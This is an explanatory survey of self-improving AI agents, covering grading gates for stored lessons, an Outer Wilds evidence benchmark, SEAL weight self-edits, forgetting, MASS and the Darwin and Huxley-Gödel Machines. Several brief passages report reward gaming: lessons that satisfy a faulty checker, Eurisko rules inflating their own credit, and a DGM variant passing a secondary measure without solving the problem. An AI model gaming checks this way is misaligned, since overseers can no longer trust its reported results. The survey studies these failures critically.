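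A grader is most useful when it catches wrong answers that the agent accepts as right, but a grader with the same blind spots will accept them too. Giving the grader different information can therefore help more than using a stronger model. LUCID's three signs are crude, but running a query can expose a mistake that the model would miss when rereading the query. Models can still be useful graders. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 screen new rules on WebShop, the score of an agent that stored rules rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its score from 56.0% to 44.0%. A lesson that is good by itself can still conflict with advice the agent already gets, so lessons should be tested together with the rest of the harness.

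The grader should also make different errors from the final test. Both gates use the same kinds of benchmark checkers that later score the agent. A lesson that taught the agent to satisfy a faulty checker, such as the one that rejected "$0.00" in the Salesforce tests, would pass the gate and raise the final score without making the agent more useful.

Testing each lesson takes a lot of compute. The default gate of Tang and colleagues uses 40 tasks per lesson. If the harness runs each task with and without the lesson, that is 80 runs per lesson, or up to 240 per finished task, since each finished task can produce up to three candidate lessons. Their reported experiments took about 555,000 model calls. A lesson has to be useful many times to justify that much testing, and a comparison at equal compute should include the test runs.

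Small tests can also accept bad lessons and reject harmless ones. A lesson that fails in 10% of relevant cases has about a 19% chance of passing all 16 in a test. If an agent solves each of 16 old tasks 95% of the time, with or without a new lesson, and each version runs once per task, there is about a 54% chance that the agent will fail at least one task with the lesson that it passed without it. The gate would then reject a harmless lesson. Repeated runs reduce both kinds of error but use even more compute.

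Strict limits also exclude lessons that do more good than harm. Most of the 101 rejections were probably correct, given how often those lessons failed. But the default gate would also reject a lesson that rescues eight tasks and spoils one, even though that lesson may be worth keeping if the spoiled task is easy to redo.

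## An agent in Outer Wilds: knowing, having evidence and making progress

An agent can answer questions about its surroundings correctly without having learned anything there. In *Answering Without Arriving*, Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) sent an agent through simulated houses to find an object, then asked it what lay along the way. It never reached the object in 200 episodes, yet it answered 45.5% of 800 multiple-choice questions correctly. The same model scored 45.4% without images, and guessing would have given 33.0%. With images from the correct route, it scored 57.4%. Some of that gain may have come from counting the images, because their number matched the answer 59.5% of the time on questions about how many rooms the route crossed.

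*AstronautBench* (Yu and Tian, 2026) requires an agent to show where it learned each answer, and separately measures how far the agent gets in the game world.

### A solar system that resets

Outer Wilds is a 2019 video game set in a small solar system whose sun explodes after about 22 minutes. The player then wakes up at the same campfire with every physical change undone, and keeps only what they have learned. Each loop is one episode.

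Most progress depends on knowledge from elsewhere in the game. For example, an electrical layer blocks the core of one planet, but a player can get through by riding inside a jellyfish, which insulates against electricity. Another site opens only once enough sand has drained away, about eight minutes into the episode at the earliest. The ship's log collects rumors, which are short facts about places the player has heard of.

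The agent's weights stay fixed. A language model, the planner, looks at the current view and picks the next action while the game is paused. It can write the gamepad inputs itself or give an instruction to a controller, a small neural network that Yu and Tian trained on five hours of human play. After each action, the planner adds records to a memory store. A record names a thing, lists some of its properties and cites the video frames that support them. The harness never changes or deletes a record. The planner can also look at frames from earlier episodes.

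### Three measurements after each episode

The first measurement is progress. A program counts the named places the agent has entered and the rumor facts it has revealed, and hides these counts from the agent.

Next, the model answers 164 questions that Yu and Tian wrote from the game's fan wiki, such as who has the launch codes. It must support each answer by citing up to three stretches of its own recorded play, with its position at the time, or else reply that it doesn't have enough evidence.

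The last measurement is whether the evidence supports the answer. A program checks that the cited frames exist and that the position matches the recording. If the answer is correct, a judge looks at the frames without seeing the reference answer and decides whether they show what the agent claims about the subject of the question.

A correct answer with support earns one point and a correct answer without support loses one. Wrong and missing answers count as zero. If C answers are correct and S of those are supported, then

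score = 100 × (2S − C) / 164.

The score therefore rises only when evidence supports more than half of any additional correct answers. This rule discourages agents from recalling answers from training, but it also means that an agent that knows an answer and has no evidence for it would score higher by giving a wrong one.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, the two models that Yu and Tian tested as planners, also served as judges, and each judged every answer. They almost always agreed on which answers were correct. On whether the evidence supported a correct answer, they agreed in 92.4% of 275 cases when GPT-6.1 Sol had played, but in only 61.8% of 76 cases when Gemini had. Cohen's kappa corrects such figures for chance:

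κ = (p − e) / (1 − e),

where p is the observed agreement and e the agreement expected from how often each judge says yes. It was 0.83 for the GPT run and 0.29 for the Gemini run, where chance alone would have produced about 46% agreement. Yu and Tian didn't compare the judges with people. Two models can also agree because they make the same mistakes, as the GPT graders of stored answers did.

### Eight episodes with GPT-6.1 Sol

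| After episode | Correct answers | Supported (GPT judge) | Supported (Gemini judge) | Score (GPT judge) | Score (Gemini judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 18 | 19 | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 34 | 21 | 25 | 4.9 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 40 | 25 | 26 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 44 | 26 | 30 | 4.9 | 9.8 |

From the first episode to the last, correct answers rose from 14.6% to 26.8% of all questions. These figures use the GPT judge's counts, which differ from the Gemini judge's by at most one in these episodes. The share of correct answers with support fell from 75–79% to 59–68%, depending on the judge. There were 20 more correct answers after the last episode than after the first, while the number with support rose by 8 according to the GPT judge and 11 according to the Gemini judge. The score rises only when supported answers make up more than half of the increase, so it fell under the GPT judge and rose under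 the Gemini judge.

The agent revealed nine rumor facts by the end of episode 3 and none afterward, while the number of places it had reached went from 44 to 57. The memory store grew from 618 records to 1,046 over the same five episodes. That growth is a poor measure of knowledge because the planner writes a new record whenever it sees a known fact again, and the 1,046 records concern only about 40 things.

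### Recall, old records or new discoveries

Outer Wilds has been public since 2019, and both models may know it from training. The first question round came after the first episode, so nobody can tell how many of the model's 24 correct answers in that round it could have given without playing. In *AgentOdyssey*, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by quizzing models on computer-generated text games before play and discarding any game the models already knew too much about. In one of the remaining games, GPT-5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 36.5% before play to 71.3% afterward.

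GPT-6.1 Sol doesn't seem to have recited what it knew about Outer Wilds, though. After the last episode, it attempted only 48 of the 164 questions and got none of the ten about procedures right, even though the answers are on a public wiki. Having to give evidence probably kept it from using much of what it remembered from training.

A correct answer without support doesn't necessarily come from training. The agent may have seen the fact and cited the wrong frames. The judges also had no reference pictures, so they could reject a frame that shows the right character but not the character's name. Some facts are also hard to show in a few frames. The GPT judge found support for all four correct answers about locations but for none of the three about timing. Support doesn't rule out recall either, since a model can remember an answer from training and then look for a frame that fits.

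Of the 21 answers that became correct after episode 3, 12 cited only evidence from earlier episodes. The agent might have recorded a detail early and understood it later, which would be learning without new observation. But the number of correct answers grew by only ten in that time, because others stopped being correct. Over the whole run, answers became correct 59 times and 44 were correct at the end, so the agent lost a correct answer at least 15 times. With that much turnover, some of the 12 may be answers the model would have given earlier on a second try. Asking every question several times with the memory store from episode 3 would show how many.

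The other nine cite at least some evidence from the episode that had just ended, as one would expect from new discoveries. Even these may not be new, because a citation shows where the evidence is but not when the agent first learned the fact. The agent may have returned to a familiar place and cited the latest sighting.

### Knowing where to go and getting there

Gemini 4 Argon did much worse as a planner. It went from one correct answer to 13 or 14, depending on the judge, reached 30 places and found one rumor fact. Its final score was −0.6 under the GPT judge and 4.9 under the Gemini judge. It also took only about 133 actions per episode over the first seven episodes, compared with about 314 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini may have learned less because it did less, rather than because it made poorer use of what it saw.

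With the memory store, GPT-6.1 Sol reached 57 places and found nine rumor facts, compared with 47 and six without it. This comparison doesn't isolate the store's effect, because the planner without it could still look at frames from earlier episodes. Also, only the planner with the store knew that it would have to answer questions about the world, and this may have changed how it explored. Each condition had just one run, so the gap could be luck.

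When the agent fails to carry out an action, it can look as if it lacks knowledge. Suppose it knows that a ruin holds an inscription but crashes the ship on the way. It then reveals no rumor and can't answer questions about the inscription later. The controller was unreliable and carried out only 20% of the actions in the main run. For the rest, the planner wrote up to 9.5 seconds of gamepad inputs at a time and didn't see the view again until they ended. The controller also stayed fixed, so practice could not improve the agent's flying.

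Yu and Tian therefore can't tell whether the rumors stopped because of bad plans, bad control or lack of time. They suggest testing agents that receive the knowledge, or reliable control, from the start. Results from simpler worlds make too little exploration a plausible cause. In the text game, where control is no obstacle, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5's knowledge rose for about 300 of 500 steps and then leveled off as the model stopped exploring. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) also found that too little exploration held agents back more than trouble retrieving what they had stored.

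### Worlds that a model can't know in advance

One way to rule out prior knowledge is to ask the same question in two environments where the answers differ. *Grounded, or a Good Guesser?* (Shelton, Wingerd and colleagues, 2025) does this in the building game Minecraft. One question asks whether there are cobwebs on the houses to the southwest, and the answer is yes in one world and no in the other. A model that reads only the text cannot tell the worlds apart, so if it gives the same answer twice, it gets exactly one right. GPT-4o scored 50.7% without images and 82.7% with screenshots from people who had explored the worlds. Because people did the exploring, the second score shows that the questions are answerable, but not that an agent could find the evidence. A modified Outer Wilds in which a different character holds the launch codes would allow the same comparison.

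Another way is to build a world whose rules contradict what a model knows. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *ExplorationBench*, invented a small programming language and gave models a manual that is wrong about many of its rules. The command EMIT(100) prints 127, because the language combines every whole number with 27 before using it. It compares the two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ:

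1100100 (100) and 0011011 (27) give 1111111 (127).

Each model saw ten worked examples and then ran its own test programs over four rounds. After every round, it answered 70 new tasks in a copy of the conversation where it had no access to the language, and an interpreter checked the answers. No run scored above 15.7% before the first round. Claude Opus 5 reached 89.0% in the best of its three runs. Models given the same number of turns but no results from the language scored between 0.5% and 11.0%. Neither recall nor extra thinking can explain the gains, so this is much stronger evidence of learning than the rise in Outer Wilds.

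Even when a model had correctly stated every rule that a task required, it solved the task only 73.4% of the time. One run of Kimi K3 stated 22 of the 31 rules correctly but scored 5.7%. Inside functions, the language combines numbers with 53 instead of 27, and 69 of the 70 tasks depend on this. The model had to write 53 to get a zero inside a function, but it wrote 27, which became 46, and its program looked for an item far beyond the end of the list. Another run of the same model scored 79.0%, whereas repeated answers after the same exploration had a standard deviation of at most 4.7 points. Single runs like those in Outer Wilds can therefore be very misleading.

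*ExplorationBench* also reports that models learn more from experiments they design themselves, but much of the difference may come from selecting each model's best run. The median score was 67.4% when models chose their own experiments and 41.2% when they had to repeat the experiments from their own best run. The first figure uses the best of three runs for each model, while the second uses only one run. Averaging each model's three runs instead gives a median of 43.0%. The evidence that practice helps is stronger. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.5% when it received all the rules without exploring, and at least 73.8% in each of its three exploration runs, where it had to find the rules itself.

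*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests learning over repeated episodes, as in Outer Wilds, but with new games. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion and hard work does not. Kimi K3 improved by 16.9 points between early and late episodes when it kept complete records of earlier ones, and by 0.3 points when it kept nothing. This comparison is a removal test of memory in games whose rules the model could not have looked up. As in the invented language, knowing a rule did not guarantee good play. One agent learned which rooms of a haunted inn were safe for which guests, but it filled them without planning ahead and had no safe room left for a later guest.

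In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), the hidden rules change without warning, so a correct record can become wrong. Models normally kept the results of their own experiments but could no longer see the test cases they had completed. Leaving those cases visible raised their accuracy by 9.4 points on average, and keeping the rules constant raised it by 6.2. The models could make good use of evidence they had failed to gather themselves.

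The harness affects an agent's score even in an unfamiliar world. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) consists of puzzle games without language or instructions. People could solve all of them, while the leading models scored below 1% in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*) and 99.9% with a different one (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%*, 2026). OpenAI had already tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score without retraining it, by letting it keep its earlier reasoning and condensing the context when it grew too long (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

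## SEAL: a model that writes its own training material

An agent with a memory store has to find and reread its notes for every task. SEAL, a method from MIT, instead puts new information into the model's weights by training it on text it writes itself. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) call this text a self-edit in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. A self-edit can restate the facts in a passage or specify settings for the training.

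### The two loops

The inner loop tries out one self-edit:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a self-edit, such as a list of things the passage implies.
2. A script fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and the self-edit. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The script records the score and discards the copy.

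Suppose a passage says that a bridge opened in 1932, four years after work began. A self-edit might add that work began in 1928. A copy trained on that sentence can answer a question about the starting date without doing the subtraction.

The outer loop trains the original model to write better self-edits, using a form of reinforcement learning in which the reward depends on how well the fine-tuned copy does. For each passage, the model writes several self-edits, and the script fine-tunes the original model on those that helped most. Zweiger and colleagues also tried GRPO, the algorithm from the Qwen experiments, but found the training unstable.

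The model is self-editing when it writes a self-edit, because it proposes a change to its own training. Training in the inner loop makes the copy remember particular facts. Training in the outer loop can produce learning, because a model that has practiced on some passages may write better self-edits for others.

People decided most of the rest. For the passages, they wrote the prompt that asks for implications, chose the fine-tuning settings, and supplied the questions and the grader. MIT News reported that the model can also choose how fast and how long it trains, but that applies only to the puzzle experiment described below. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) lets the model write both its own templates for self-edits and the training settings. That work needed a different model because older Qwen models often failed to produce anything usable.

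### Facts from passages

The first experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions about them. In each of two rounds, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The script tested every self-edit three times and kept the best one for each passage. The final test used 200 other passages with 974 questions, and the model never saw the questions when it wrote its self-edits.

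| Correct answers without the passage (%) | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and implications, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and implications, after the outer loop (SEAL) | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. Implications the model wrote after the outer loop scored 7.3 points higher than those it wrote before, when each passage had its own copy of the model, and 2.8 points higher when one model trained on all 200 passages. SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1 in the first column is only about seven questions, too few to show that its implications were better. Its 4.4-point lead in the second column is more convincing.

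A different prompt helped as much as the outer loop. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the untrained model to rewrite the passage in a few different ways, it scored 49.4% with one passage at a time, compared with 47.0% for SEAL with the original prompt. Asking for a long list of implications gave 49.3%. Two rounds of the outer loop then raised the score to 55.6% with the rewriting prompt, but only to 51.8% with the long-list prompt. Part of what the model learned with the original prompt may have been to write more. But the outer loop improved the final score with all five prompts they tried, so it did more than make up for one poor prompt.

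### Puzzles chosen to be solvable

The second experiment used ARC, a set of puzzles with colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few input grids with their outputs, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Here the self-edit contains instructions for training rather than facts. The model chooses which ready-made tools to use to make extra examples, for instance by rotating or flipping the grids. It also sets the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, and decides whether to train on all the text or only on the outputs.

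Zweiger and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model that can solve few ARC puzzles, so they picked 11 training puzzles and 8 test puzzles that it could solve after fine-tuning with good settings. The outer loop tried 15 self-edits on each training puzzle and rewarded those that led to a correct answer. The model then wrote five self-edits for each test puzzle, and 29 of the 40 worked (72.5%), compared with 20% before the outer loop. With only the examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, the model solved none.

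One fixed configuration designed by people solved all eight puzzles, mostly because of how the puzzles were chosen. The model may therefore have learned a single good configuration, which would still be useful, rather than how to judge which settings a new puzzle needs. SEAL's 72.5% on these eight selected puzzles is also a poor estimate of how it would do on ARC as a whole.

### The cost of an edit

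Testing one self-edit takes about 30 to 45 seconds, because the script must fine-tune a model and then question it. One round with the passages requires 50 × 5 × 3 = 750 tests, or about six hours on two H100 chips. After the outer loop has finished, a new passage needs only one self-edit and one fine-tuning run, though that is still far more work than saving the passage to a file.

The outer loop also needs questions with known answers for every training passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these questions itself while the passage is still in its context. The model would then be grading its own study material, which carries the risks already seen with self-graded memories.

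### Catastrophic forgetting

In the main tests, no copy of the model had to learn passages one after another. An agent that learns while it works would have to, and each update could damage what it had learned from earlier ones. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

This can happen even in a model with two weights. For the input (x, y), the model outputs ux + vy, where the weights u and v both start at 0. It first trains on the fact that (1, 1) should give 2. Both weights affect this output equally, so training raises them together and stops at u = 1 and v = 1. Next it trains on the fact that (1, 0) should give 0. Only u affects this output, so training lowers u to 0 and leaves v at 1. The model now gets the new fact right, but it outputs 1 instead of 2 for (1, 1).

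The weights u = 0 and v = 2 would have satisfied both facts, but training didn't reach them because the second round didn't include the first fact. If training keeps alternating between the two facts, a method called replay, the model's output for (1, 1) at the end of each cycle rises to 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2.

To measure forgetting, researchers test every earlier task after every update and put the results in a matrix. These are invented scores for three passages:

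| Accuracy (%) | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After update 1 | 80 | | |
| After update 2 | 60 | 80 | |
| After update 3 | 50 | 70 | 80 |

Let a(t, i) be the accuracy on passage i after update t, and T the number of updates. Backward transfer is the average change since each earlier passage was new:

B = average over i < T of [a(T, i) − a(i, i)].

Here B = [(50 − 80) + (70 − 80)] / 2 = −20 points. A positive B would mean that learning later passages had helped with earlier ones. B can't be used alone, because a model that never learns anything has a backward transfer of zero. B also leaves out skills the model had before the first update, which need a separate test.

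Zweiger and colleagues ran such a test with eight self-edits in a row. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined but didn't collapse completely. They did not reward the model for keeping old facts, so the result is a baseline for SEAL without any protection against forgetting.

### Updates that preserve more

*STABLE* (2025) adds a gate to SEAL that measures the effect of each self-edit and then accepts, shrinks or rejects it. The gates on written lessons use the same idea but only accept or reject, because a sentence is harder for a script to scale down than a change to the weights.

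*Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for forgetting to the reward. The reward is the accuracy on the new passage minus a penalty proportional to the average drop in accuracy on earlier ones, which is backward transfer with the sign reversed. A model already trained with SEAL writes the implications, and the new model only chooses which layers to update, up to ten. This method improved both the learning of new passages and the retention of old ones compared with ordinary sequential fine-tuning. The model tended to choose layers where small changes affect its predictions most. This is surprising because older methods prevent forgetting by restricting changes to such weights.

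Another approach trains a model on text it has just produced. Such text is already fairly probable for the model, so training on it may change the model less than training on text from elsewhere. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) considers this kind of training well suited to avoiding forgetting. Researchers disagree about one version, self-distillation, in which a copy of the model with extra information in its context teaches a copy without it. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) argues for the method, *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) argues that it has limits, and *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026) argues for combining the weights of separately trained models instead.

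### Moving a prompt into the weights

Self-distillation can also transfer the contents of a prompt or a memory store. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, have the model read the context and write and answer questions for which the context might be useful. They then train a copy, without the context, to match the original's output probabilities and internal activity on those questions. Training changes only small additions to the model's feed-forward networks. The training data also include questions from earlier updates and some general ones, which serve as replay.

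They measure success with two rates. The consolidation rate is the share of the context's benefit that remains after the context is gone:

(score after the update, without the context − original score without it) / (original score with the context − original score without it).

The consolidation rate is a model's gain from the update divided by its gain from having the manual. If a model scores 20% without the manual, 80% with it and 71% after the update, the rate is 51/60, or 85%. The retention rate is the score on unrelated tasks after the update divided by the score before it. After 50 factual edits in sequence, a model with 14 billion weights had a consolidation rate of 88.9% and a retention rate of 99.8%. AlphaEdit, an earlier method for editing facts, reached 22.7% and 96.0%.

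These results are much better than SEAL's gradual decline might suggest, although the two experiments used different models and tasks. Dherin and colleagues showed that the weight change that matches a context differs from question to question, so some loss is to be expected. The retention rate is also an average, so a gain in one skill can hide a loss in another.

Zhang and colleagues wrote the contexts by hand and made sure each one helped the model substantially. An agent's own notes are less reliable. Many of the notes in the Salesforce tests lowered the score, and moving them into the weights would have made the harm harder to remove. A removal test should therefore come before moving any notes into the weights.

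### MASS: from a team's instructions to a habit

*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to teamwork. In its method, MASS, one model (Qwen3.6-27B) designs the workflow, does the work and judges the results. The workflow, a text added to the task, divides the work among several copies of the model and specifies what each copy should do, what it should report back and the order in which the copies work.

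Each cycle has two stages. In the first, the weights stay fixed while the model proposes a workflow, runs it, compares the result with the best so far, and uses its own criticism to propose another. In the second, the model runs the best workflow for each task 18 times and ranks the results. A script then deletes the workflow from the prompts of the top 15 runs and fine-tunes the model on the edited runs. This trains the model to work as if it had received the workflow. The first cycle used 119 runs from eight research tasks in finance, pharmacy and robotics.

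GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which took no part in the training, compared the new models' work with the original model's on three held-out tasks. They chose the new model's work in 53.9% of judgments after one cycle and 69.9% after two. The first figure is weak evidence of a general gain because the new model won 68.3% of judgments on the robotics task but only 48.3% and 45.0% on the other two.

Lee and colleagues ran a control experiment after the first cycle. Without special instructions, the original model delegated work in 1 of 110 runs, and the model from the first cycle did so in 48. When both received a general instruction to form a team of three to six specialists, the original delegated in all 110. The new model's win rate over 11 tasks was 53.5% with this instruction and 62.4% without it. Most of its advantage therefore came from delegating without being asked, which the original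 could already do when instructed, much as random rewards made Qwen write Python more often. The control was run only after the first cycle, so it doesn't explain the larger gain after the second.

They also tested the models on six public benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Original model | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|
| MLR-Bench, machine learning research (0 to 10) | 1.58 | 2.40 |
| AstaBench, research projects (0 to 1) | 0.053 | 0.067 |
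| ScienceAgentBench, scientific data analysis (%) | 28.8 | 31.7 |
| DSBench, predictions from data (0 to 1) | 0.473 | 0.482 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, command-line tasks (%) | 37.5 | 35.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs (%) | 62.6 | 61.1 |

The final model scored higher on MLR-Bench because it finished more papers. The original model delivered a paper in 31 of 60 runs and the final model in 50, and a missing paper scored zero. The delivered papers averaged 3.07 for the original model and 2.88 for the final one. If the average had stayed at 3.07, the extra papers would have raised the overall score to 2.56, above the actual 2.40. Some of the new papers may be on harder tasks, so the lower average doesn't show that the papers got worse.

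Delivering a paper within the same two-hour limit is still useful. But none of the MLR-Bench runs used delegation, so the teamwork that MASS had trained can't have directly caused the gain. The gain also varied a lot between tasks. A test that treated the 12 tasks as the sample gave a p-value of 0.23, so the result may not carry over to other research tasks. The small losses on the two coding benchmarks could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the training helped with coding.

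MASS may also have made the model better at finding workflows. When the original model carried out workflows found by the first-cycle model, the results beat those from workflows it had found itself in 64% of judgments. The same model carried out both sets of workflows, but the first-cycle model had also judged the candidates during its search. Its verdicts agreed with the outside judges 91% of the time, up from 73%, so the better workflows may have come from better selection as well as better proposals.

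The experiments don't show whether searching for good workflows was necessary. Testing this would require training another copy on runs that used only the general instruction to form a team.

### The weights or a file

A stored note helps only if the harness retrieves it, and a search for similar tasks can miss a lesson that is relevant in a less obvious way. A change in the weights can affect any answer. Jyothish Pari, one of SEAL's creators, gave VentureBeat the example of a coding assistant that needs to absorb a company's own software framework. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026) adds that the weights can combine experiences into patterns that no single note states, such as a preference that a user shows only gradually. It describes knowledge in the weights as connected but inexact, while separate records keep exact details without connecting them.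 Details that must be exact, such as a price or a customer's address, therefore belong in a file.

Knowledge in the weights is quicker to use because the model doesn't have to find and read a note first, but it usually takes longer to store. *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation* speeds up storage by training a second network to produce the weight changes, without fine-tuning the model for each new experience.

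A file is much easier to check and correct than a model's weights. The Salesforce researchers found the advice about unavailable APIs by reading the notes, and anyone could have deleted it. A false belief in the weights shows up only when someone asks a question that depends on it, and it may affect answers on other subjects. SEAL's fine-tuning does keep each change in a small set of added weights, called an adapter, which a developer can remove unless someone has merged it into the model. Later updates make this harder. If the third of 50 updates turns out to be wrong, restoring the weights from before it also discards the 47 that followed, while removing only the third keeps later updates that were trained on top of it.

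## Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents: agents that rewrite their own code

Much of an agent's harness is ordinary program code, so an agent that can write software can also rewrite parts of itself. In 2025 and 2026, several teams built coding agents that edit their own prompts, tools and control code. These edits leave the model's weights fixed, whereas SEAL's self-edits update them. A rewritten agent may be better at its tasks, at making the next rewrite, or both. Progress can speed itself up only if the agent gets better at rewriting itself, which is much harder to measure than its performance on coding tasks.

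### Eurisko and the Gödel machine

Douglas Lenat began work on Eurisko in 1976. His earlier program, AM, had explored mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, by Lenat and Brown, says AM was apparently limited because it couldn't discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Lenat therefore had Eurisko explore heuristics too, using rules that could create and change other rules.

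Eurisko also designed fleets for the war game Traveller and tested them in simulated battles. Each concept in the program had a Worth of up to 1,000 and a record of its creator. George Johnson describes how the Worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100 after Eurisko found that armor could easily stop them. At first every record named Lenat as the creator, but over time more and more named the heuristic that had produced the concept. Some rules gained credit without doing useful work, because rules could change the records that determined their value.

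In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter design, the Gödel machine. It searches for a proof that a change to its own code will increase its expected future reward, and makes the change only after finding one. The calculation includes the time spent searching, which the machine could have used to earn reward. Requiring a proof rules out harmful changes as long as the machine's assumptions are true, but it also rules out every useful change whose benefit the machine can't prove.

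Almost no change to a modern agent's code can be proved helpful in advance. A tool for running tests might help one model and confuse another, and nobody can tell which from the code alone. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests changes by experiment instead of requiring proof that they help.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and can view or replace whole files. The search then repeats five steps:

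1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favors agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
2. A language model reads the parent's code and the record of a task it attempted, and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent carries out the proposal by editing its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts 50 more, and in one experiment the strongest agents attempted another 140.
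5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Suppose an agent keeps breaking long files because its only editing tool replaces the whole file. The model in step 2 might propose a tool that replaces just a few lines. The parent adds that tool to its code, and the benchmark shows whether the new agent solves more tasks.

The archive lets the search recover from bad changes. Two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

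The prompt for step 2 tells the model to suggest something useful for any software project, but it also includes the hidden tests for the failed task and their results. The agents don't see these tests while they work, but the benchmark tasks still help produce and select the changes, so they aren't held out.

### Results on coding tasks

Zhang and colleagues ran the search for 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs, and separately on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. On SWE-bench, the first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best agent solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set.

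The full set has 225 tasks. If the best agent again solved 19 of the 50 tasks used in the search, it solved 50 of the other 175, or about 29%. By the same calculation, the first agent solved about 14% of those. The gain outside the search tasks was therefore about 14 points, compared with 24 points on the search tasks. The success rate still doubled, but, as in the RSEA experiment, scores on the tasks used for selection overstated the progress.

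Tests in new settings support the view that the agents really had improved:

| Test | First agent (%) | Evolved agent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, model replaced by o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench, model replaced by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Agent evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Agent evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench did nearly as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues evolved an agent using only Polyglot's Python tasks. It did about as well in other languages as an agent evolved on tasks in all of Polyglot's languages.

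The improvements were ordinary software engineering. The evolved agents could view selected lines in a file and replace specific text. They also made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best. Several attempts use more compute than one, so these results don't show an improvement at equal compute.

In a separate experiment, one variant scored well on a secondary measure without solving the problem behind it.

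### Better at tasks or better at improving agents

Zhang and colleagues assumed that a better coding agent is also better at improving agents, because an agent that edits its own program is doing a coding task. Coding skill plausibly helps with making the edit, but improving an agent also requires working out what to change, and in DGM a human-written prompt guides that decision.

One control experiment indirectly tested whether better coding agents are also better at editing agents. The first agent made every edit, so the search could produce better coding agents but never use them as editors. Scores rose at first but soon leveled off, while the full system kept improving and finished ahead on both benchmarks. Both versions had an archive, so the difference is evidence that the evolved agents were better editors. Another control kept only the latest working agent. It also did worse than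 the full system, because one bad edit made later improvements harder.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested the assumption more directly by comparing agents' own scores with those of their descendants. They borrowed the biologist Julian Huxley's idea of a clade, which is an ancestor together with all its descendants. Take a small family tree in which A and B are both children of the first agent and every agent has attempted 20 tasks:

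| Agent | Parent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| A | first agent | 10 |
| A1 | A | 9 |
| A2 | A | 8 |
| B | first agent | 8 |
| B1 | B | 11 |
| B2 | B1 | 14 |

A scores 50% and B scores 40%, but A's clade solved 27 of 60 tasks (45%), while B's solved 33 of 60 (55%). A's children are worse than A, while B's descendants keep getting better, so B looks like the better parent if the aim is to produce the best possible final agent.

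The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) chooses parents by the success rate of each agent's clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. For each agent, it draws a random success rate that is plausible given the clade's results, then edits the agent with the highest draw. Draws vary widely when a clade has few results, so HGM still sometimes picks an agent with little testing behind it. HGM also tests agents one task at a time, so it can stop testing an agent that keeps failing.

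Wang and colleagues tested how well each measure predicts success by correlating it with the best score among each agent's descendants in finished searches. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none. In DGM's searches, the correlation for an agent's own score was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot. In searches by SICA, a similar system, it was 0.44 and 0.27. For HGM's clade measure, it was 0.78 and 0.63. To make the test fair, Wang and colleagues left the agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant out of the clade measure.

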